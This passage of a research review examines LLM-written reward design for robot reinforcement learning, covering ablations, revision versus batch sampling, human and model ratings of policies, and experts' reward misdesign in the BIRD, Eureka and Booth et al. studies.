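In 2023, Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's average normalised score fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 no longer received the component values. In BIRD's ablation with Opus 5, adding component feedback brought no clear benefit. These results may not conflict, because the first is a relative loss and BIRD measures differences in standard deviations between searches. If a method succeeds 60% of the time with the values, a 28.6% loss would bring it to 43%. With a standard deviation of 0.3, that difference is 0.57 on BIRD's scale, which the ablation would probably have detected if it held across tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.45, it is 0.38, which could easily go unnoticed.

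If the difference is real, the most obvious explanation is that Opus 5 may make fewer of the scaling mistakes that Eureka's statistics are good at exposing. During the researchers' search for better methods, a program checked whether each new reward function scored an expert's recorded run higher than a random one. It rejected none of about 600 candidates. The test is easy to pass, but the result suggests that gross errors were rare.

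Opus 5's training data may also have included the benchmarks' own reward functions. Meta-World and MuJoCo are public, and the researchers acknowledge that some information about the tasks could have leaked into the models. GPT-4 was less likely to have this advantage in 2023, because the Eureka benchmarks were released around or after its training cutoff. A model that has partly memorized a benchmark's reward function will need less help revising its first attempt.

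When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, the results got worse but still matched or beat the hand-written rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks. Both models received the full statistics, so the test doesn't show whether a weaker model gains more from them.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that recent models still benefit from this kind of help. Their system had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write a reflection on the training results before planning any changes. When they removed the written reflections but kept the raw training feedback, performance on three tasks fell by 53.3% on average. Worse interpretation of the numbers may not explain the whole drop, because one of the three tasks was block stacking, where their results vary a great deal, and the reflections also include an analysis of the task before the first round. Still, as in BIRD, a digested version of the feedback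 helped more than the figures alone.

Task difficulty is another possible explanation. Eureka's losses were largest on tasks with many observed variables, and none of BIRD's nine ablation tasks involves a five-fingered hand or a humanoid. *PROF* (2025) found a similar pattern in offline imitation learning, where an agent learns from recorded data rather than by trial and error. One round of revising the reward worked best on simple MuJoCo tasks, and further rounds risked making the reward worse. Two rounds worked best on Adroit, a set of harder robot-hand tasks.

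The ablations also differed in what other feedback the model had when component values were removed or added. Ma and colleagues left GPT-4 with only snapshots of the task score. In BIRD, Eureka and CARD already include component statistics, while RDA has a written critique from a VLM instead. The paper doesn't list which baselines it used to test each choice. If the researchers could add per-component feedback only to RDA, they tested whether statistics help a model that already has a written description of the robot's faults, which is a much harder test.

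Nobody has tested any of these explanations. BIRD didn't systematically vary the model and lists this among its limitations. To test them, someone could run Eureka on the ShadowHand with and without component values, using both an old and a new model. The old model's weakness would be the likely explanation if the values helped only that model, while the choice of tasks would be the likely explanation if they helped both.

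### One large batch or several small ones

BIRD also tests whether revising a reward is better than writing a new one. The researchers ran Eureka on all ten Meta-World tasks and arranged the same number of candidates in different ways. With 16 candidates, for example, Opus 5 could write all of them at once with no feedback, write two batches of eight, or revise a single reward 15 times. The researchers scored each arrangement by the highest success rate among its 16 candidates.

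The arrangement made no clear difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (drawer-open, peg-insert and pick-place), the single batch of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. These are three of the four tasks that the published methods hadn't already solved. On the fourth, push, fewer rounds looked slightly better, but the difference was within the variation between searches.

So feedback helped on tasks where first attempts tended to fail, and there was little left to fix on the others. Like Eureka's original test, the sweep doesn't separate the effect of the statistics from the effect of the earlier code.

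With 80 candidates, revision no longer clearly helped, even on the hard tasks. Averaged over all ten tasks, one batch of 80 unrevised rewards had a success rate 0.01 higher than Eureka's usual five rounds of 16 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.02). On push, pick-place and peg-insert, it was 0.04 higher (−0.02 to 0.10). Ten rounds of eight did about as well as the single batch.

Revision did better in the smaller comparison of 32 candidates with GPT-4, but the full comparison of 80 with Opus 5 suggests that revision is the worse choice, at least on tasks like these.

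The benefit of feedback shrinks as the number of candidates grows, probably because a larger batch is more likely to include a success by luck. If each first attempt has a 5% chance of solving the task, 16 attempts will include a success 56% of the time and 80 attempts 98% of the time. In such a case, feedback mostly saves training runs. Someone with enough computers to train all 80 policies at once might prefer a single batch without feedback, because it takes no longer than one round.

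Splitting the 80 candidates unevenly made little difference either. One schedule started with a batch of 40 and shrank to 5, and the other used the same sizes in roughly the reverse order. Their success rates differed by 0.01, well within the uncertainty.

First attempts don't always get close enough for luck to finish the job. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) presents LIMEN, a system in which the language model writes the reward and also chooses what the agent observes. The experimenters compared its search with 30 independent attempts that had no feedback or selection:

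| Task | Average of 30 independent attempts | Best result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| XMiniGrid, medium | 2.1% | 97% |
| XMiniGrid, hard | 0.8% | 76% |
| Go1, a four-legged robot | 21.5% | 55% |
| Panda, a robot arm | 10.9% | 67% |

Comparing an average with the best result of a search is unfair, but even the best of the 30 attempts fell far short on every task. Rich statistics can't explain the gap, because LIMEN's model gets only a score as feedback. The model can also fail in more ways on these tasks, since a good reward doesn't help an agent that can't observe what the reward depends on.

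### Revision doesn't lead back to the reference reward

BIRD measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, which the benchmark's designers wrote. This tested whether a model that keeps improving its reward ends up with one like theirs.

They used a measure called EPIC. It first strips both rewards of shaping, meaning bonuses for progress that cancel out over time and don't change which behaviour is best. It then compares what remains over a sample of moves. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two stripped rewards, the distance is

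$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards that always agree have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have $\rho = 0$ and a distance of about 0.71.

On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were a distance of about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Rewards from the Gran Turismo method, which BIRD runs without a human critic, were about 0.3 away, and random rewards were 0.65 away. On four MuJoCo tasks, the methods' rewards were between 0.3 and 0.45 away, and random rewards were 0.74 away.

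Opus 5's first rewards were therefore already fairly close, and revision generally didn't bring them closer. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for every method over five rounds, by 0.06 at most. Of the 40 method-task pairs, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, the distance rose for Eureka and RDA and stayed level for Gran Turismo. It fell only for CARD, mainly because CARD's first rewards for Reacher and Swimmer had been little better than random.

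Closeness to the reference reward also had almost no relation to performance. The correlation between distance from that reward and a policy's rank on the task was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

Ma and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-4. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the hand-written ones and outperformed them, and the correlation was weakest on the hardest tasks. Ma and colleagues suggested that hand-written rewards for hard tasks are further from optimal, which leaves more room for rewards that are both different and better.

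Revision can still be useful despite the EPIC result, because a reward can become easier to learn from without getting closer to the reference reward. The researchers also sampled moves from policies that were already competent. A revision that helps an unskilled arm find the drawer handle changes the reward mostly in situations that a competent arm never gets into, so it would barely affect this measurement.

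### ERA-U and ERA-S

The researchers also used BIRD to look for a better method. They started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on the four unsolved Meta-World tasks, keeping changes that seemed promising. The last configuration, ERA-U, has the model describe the idea behind a reward before writing the code, as RF-Agent does. ERA-U also judges each policy at the checkpoint where it scored highest on the reward it was trained with.

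Three of the configurations show how hard it is to credit any one change:

| Configuration | Training steps (millions) | Success rate compared with RDA |
|---|---|---|
| Design idea written first, expert recordings available, shortened training | 11.4 | +0.13 (−0.01 to +0.25) |
| The same without the recordings | 13.5 | +0.01 (−0.11 to +0.12) |
| ERA-U: no recordings, peak checkpoint, full training | 40.0 | +0.21 (+0.11 to +0.32) |

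The recordings were used in the check that had rejected none of the 600 candidates. But the system also showed the model how much reward each function gave the expert, and losing that information may have hurt performance. Chance is an equally plausible explanation, because removing the check from an earlier configuration had made no difference. The final step both added the peak checkpoint and tripled the training, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the checkpoint.

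In ERA-U, Opus 5 looks at frames from each policy's runs and rates how completely the policy did the task, and ERA-U selects the policy with the highest rating. It never receives a task score or the reference reward. ERA-S has the same settings but ranks policies by the reference reward, which its prompt probably includes too.

The researchers ranked all eight methods with the Bradley–Terry model, treating each task as a set of contests. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. They kept those places when the researchers left out the four tasks used to develop ERA-U, and when they left out every task used during development. Every method got the maximum score on InvertedPendulum. Of the other 20 tasks, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U on three, and published methods on seven. ERA-S and ERA-U tied for the highest average on the remaining task.

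As expected, the reference reward ranked policies better than a VLM did, because the final measure was the benchmark's own score. ERA-U still came second, ahead of several methods that had access to the reference reward, because its well-chosen loop made up for the VLM's lower accuracy.

Both methods may have benefited from warm starts, which begin each new policy from the best one so far. A policy in the fifth round can build on four earlier rounds of training, while each of Eureka's policies is trained for only a million steps. But warm starts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because RDA also uses them and ranked below REvolve, and they weren't among the four choices that clearly helped.

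### A comparison without human critics

REvolve was the strongest of the published methods, but BIRD tested it without the human feedback it was designed to use. The conference slides for *REvolve* list "Human as fitness functions" among its contributions. BIRD instead used the reference reward for ranking and collected no checkbox feedback on the policies. REvolve's good result is therefore evidence for its search method, not for the human feedback that had raised its ratings in its own experiments.

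No method in the main comparison received human critique. BIRD can represent it, since the 14 configurations include the interactive version of Text2Reward, but the researchers didn't run that version in the main comparison. The results therefore provide some evidence about component values, scores and summaries, but not about whether a person's comments would have worked better than all of them.

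The written critiques in RDA and ERA-U are the nearest substitute, but they may not be a close one. In the Gran Turismo experiments, a person's comments led to clean driving far more often than a model's text did, though that model wasn't allowed to give opinions.

Filling the gap for one baseline would take about six hours of human work, assuming two minutes per comment. A search with five rounds has four points at which a comment can influence the next version, so five searches on each of the nine ablation tasks would need $9 \times 5 \times 4 = 180$ comments. The work would be spread over the time it takes to train the policies. Choosing what to measure would be harder, because the benchmark's score does not reflect whether a movement looks right.

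## What people see that task scores miss, and where human judgement fails

BIRD's ablation and rankings both measured success with the benchmarks' own metrics, so they couldn't detect a policy that scored well by moving badly. To look for such policies, two of the researchers on *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rated 257 video clips for completion (how fully the robot did the task) and naturalness (how closely its way of doing the task matched what the rater expected).

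Each clip showed one episode of a policy trained with one of the compared methods. The raters saw the clips in random order, with the task description but not the method's name. They rated the clips on five-point scales and recorded how confident they were. On the MuJoCo tasks, they rated only completion.

Both raters knew the tasks better than most viewers would, and they knew the purpose of the study. They both rated only about 25 of the clips, so most clips had a single rater.

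### Two ways to disagree with a score

The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark's scores for the same episodes, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rank correlation is 1 if the ratings and the scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
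| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

In Meta-World tasks, a viewer can usually see whether the drawer is open or the peg is in the hole. MuJoCo's running tasks are harder to rate because their scores depend on distance and speed.

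The correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench are both low, but people's average marks were higher than the benchmark's on the care tasks in Assistax and much lower on HumanoidBench. In the care tasks, people saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching the right spot, so they were probably wrong more often than the score was. On HumanoidBench, the reward gave credit for movement that people didn't accept as walking or crawling, and the score was probably wrong more often.

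### Walking without a gait

For HumanoidBench, the study used the reference reward as the score, with a total of 700 per episode counting as 100%. Nine of the 67 trained policies scored above 75%, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, giving each 2 or lower out of 5.

Low-scoring policies looked just as strange as the nine, however. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible. To check that the reward was the problem, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the best trained policies.

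The paper that introduced the benchmark, *HumanoidBench* (2024), gives the formulas. The walking reward multiplies four factors, each at most 1:

$$R_{\text{walk}} = \text{height} \times \text{upright} \times \text{effort} \times \text{speed}$$

The robot gets full marks if its head is at least 1.65 metres up, its torso is nearly vertical, and it moves at 1 metre per second or faster. The effort factor is meant to discourage wild movements, but it never falls below 0.8, so a robot that flails its limbs loses at most a fifth of its reward. No factor depends on how the legs move. The paper defines speed relative to the robot's own body. That definition should have ruled out travelling backwards, so the hopping policy suggests that the code measures speed differently.

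The crawling reward adds its terms instead of multiplying them. Inside the tunnel, it is

$$R_{\text{crawl}} = 0.1\,e + 0.25\,h + 0.25\,o + 0.4\,s$$

where $e$ stands for low effort, $h$ for the right height, $o$ for the right orientation and $s$ for speed. A robot that holds the crawling posture without going anywhere can collect 0.6 per step, or 600 over a full episode. That is 86% of the 700 needed for full marks.

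BIRD's main comparison used a better task score for crawling, the robot's forward speed, on which a motionless robot would score close to zero. But Eureka, REvolve and the other methods that rank by the reference reward would still have kept a policy that left the robot motionless during their searches.

A person notices this kind of failure at once, and the raters were highly confident in all 73 of their naturalness ratings. But they only gave ratings, and nobody wrote a critique of the flailing humanoids for the language model, so the study doesn't show whether comments would have fixed them. A comment such as "it should step with one leg and then the other" would identify something the reward leaves out. In Eureka's humanoid dialogue, comments led to a slower runner that viewers preferred, but GPT-4 failed to turn a similar request into a working reward term, though Opus 5 might succeed.

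### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

One task in *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) has a robot scratch an itch on a patient's arm, with a target force of 3 newtons and a target tool speed of 0.1 metres per second. One policy in the BIRD study scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers cite a safety standard for robots that work near people and describe this force as enough to cause severe pain.

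The reference reward contains a term for force. When the tool is near the itch, the scratching reward is proportional to

$$\frac{f}{f^*}\, e^{-f/f^*}$$

where $f$ is the force and $f^*$ the target of 3 newtons. At the right speed, it pays these shares of its maximum:

| Force (newtons) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 15 | 9% |
| 30 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 0% |

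The term never becomes negative, so crushing the arm lowers the robot's reward no more than not touching it does. The robot gets a separate reward for keeping the tool near the itch, whatever the force. With the published weights, the robot loses less than 0.04% of the highest possible total for an episode when it applies 3,000 newtons for a single step.

Assistax also has a preference reward, based on how a patient wants to be treated. By default, it gives full reward for forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons and falls towards zero outside that range. It also covers speed and penalises repeated poking. The scratching policy scored poorly on it. A single bad moment would barely have lowered the score, so the policy was probably too rough, too fast or too jerky for much of the episode.

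This is a failure of the reference reward, but a human critic would struggle to catch it. A clip can show the tool resting on the arm without showing whether it presses with 3 newtons or 3,000. A person who sees only the video might comment that the scratching looks fine, which would give the language model a reason to leave the reward unchanged.

The missing contact-force value is easy to get, because the simulator already gives it to the robot as an observation. The critic would need to see the highest force as well as the average, because one step at 3,000 newtons adds only 3 newtons to the average of a 1,000-step episode, which could look like a slightly firm scratch. With the peak value next to the video, even someone who knows nothing about reward functions could object to a force that high.

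The simulation may exaggerate the force. Hinckeldey and colleagues use only rigid bodies to make it fast, and an arm without soft tissue can produce brief spikes in force. But a real force of that size would affect the reward in the same way.

### How far two people agree on what looks natural

The two raters' completion marks had a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.54 for their naturalness marks. The researchers conclude that people find it harder to agree on naturalness. This is plausible, but the naturalness correlation comes from only 17 clips.

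The difference looks smaller on other measures. The raters gave the same naturalness mark 53% of the time and the same completion mark 42% of the time, and their naturalness marks were slightly closer together on average. If most clips get similar marks, two people can nearly agree on every clip and still rank the clips differently. Some of the disagreement may also come from inconsistency within each rater. When the same person unknowingly rated a clip twice, the correlation between the two marks was 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness.

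The naturalness and completion marks had a correlation of 0.83 over 214 clips, and a robot that failed at the task usually looked unnatural as well. Asking about naturalness added most when the two marks differed. Of the 75 clips with high completion, 11 had low naturalness, and a search that used only the completion marks would have accepted them.

One person's idea of natural movement may not be a good target for everyone. The raters were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. People may agree that a humanoid shouldn't flail but have no shared idea of how a robot arm should close a drawer.

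### A model's marks for good policies

The researchers also had Opus 5 rate completion, as it does when ranking policies in RDA and ERA-U. They measured how far each rating was from the benchmark score on a scale from 0 to 1. People were off by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy scored low, medium or high. Opus 5 did about as well as people on low-scoring policies and slightly better on medium ones, but its average error rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring ones.

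The researchers suggest that a search guided by such a model gets a weaker ranking signal as its policies improve, which could limit how good they become. But large errors don't necessarily weaken the ranking. If three policies score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it is off by 0.4 every time but still ranks them correctly. The search depends on the order being right, and the published averages don't show how often it was.

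The benchmark score is also an imperfect standard, because a flailing humanoid can receive a high reference reward. A judge that rightly gives it a low mark will then be far from the benchmark. But this can't easily explain why Opus 5's marks were further from the benchmark than people's, since people also gave the humanoids low marks.

People could also tell when a clip didn't show enough to judge, an advantage the averages don't capture. Some camera views hid the part of the scene that mattered, and a VLM judge scored those clips anyway. The researchers noticed the problem when they watched the clips, and they rendered them again from a better angle. The raters could flag a clip as impossible to judge, and did so 13 times.

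Raters' stated confidence was a less useful sign of error. Ratings made with high confidence were off by about 0.19, those with medium confidence by 0.32 and those with low confidence by 0.27. These differences are uncertain, but checking only the ratings people felt unsure about would have missed many errors.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Some human critics describe what they see and also tell the model how to change the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how well experts choose rewards themselves. It also includes the survey, with 24 respondents, that Ma and colleagues cite for the figure that 92% design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight teams of self-driving car researchers that described their process had used trial and error too.

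Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where the agent must avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

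A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things. In 53% of cases, the submitted reward favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The submitted values were:

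| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Only hungry | 0.3 |
| Only thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 points per step. In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps away. If the agent goes there and gets thirsty, it has to walk back hungry and thirsty and loses 9 points, whereas nine more drinks would have given it 2.7. Eating gives only 0.7 more per step than drinking, so the agent would need about 17 meals to make up the difference of 11.7. It gets thirsty after ten steps on average, so it does better by never eating.

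Most participants (83%) set reward values by ranking how good each state is. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

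Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitted rewards, which suit one learning algorithm at the expense of others. They retrained each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and settled on one that worked in the easiest layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had rejected an earlier reward that did clearly better with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant's earlier reward kept an agent trained with the DDQN algorithm fed for an average of about 28 of the 200 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the final choice.

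The 68% figure probably overstates how badly the participants did. A difference of four steps per episode was enough to count, even if it appeared with only one of the three algorithms. Participants were also competing for a bonus with an algorithm they chose, so they had good reason to fit the reward to that algorithm. Doing so becomes a problem when someone uses the reward with a different algorithm.

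Rewards can transfer badly from one training setup to another. In a larger computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 rewards under different discount factors, which set how much future reward counts. The rankings of the rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. An expert who thinks a penalty of 0.5 is about right may therefore be relying on experience with a learner that behaves differently from the one in the current search.

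### Describing a fault or prescribing a weight

These errors give more reason to doubt human advice such as "double the speed bonus" than comments such as "it stays at the water and never eats". Someone giving advice on a weight has to predict how rewards will add up over an episode and what a particular algorithm will learn from them. The experts often got this wrong even with only four numbers to set. Describing a fault only requires watching the agent and knowing what it was supposed to do.

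Booth and colleagues didn't ask anyone to critique an agent's behaviour, so their study can't directly compare such critiques with advice on weights. Their participants also worked for only an hour on one small task. A person's advice on weights can still be worth trying in a search that trains a policy with each suggestion and discards the failures, but it is riskier in one like the Eureka dialogue, which had no such safeguard.
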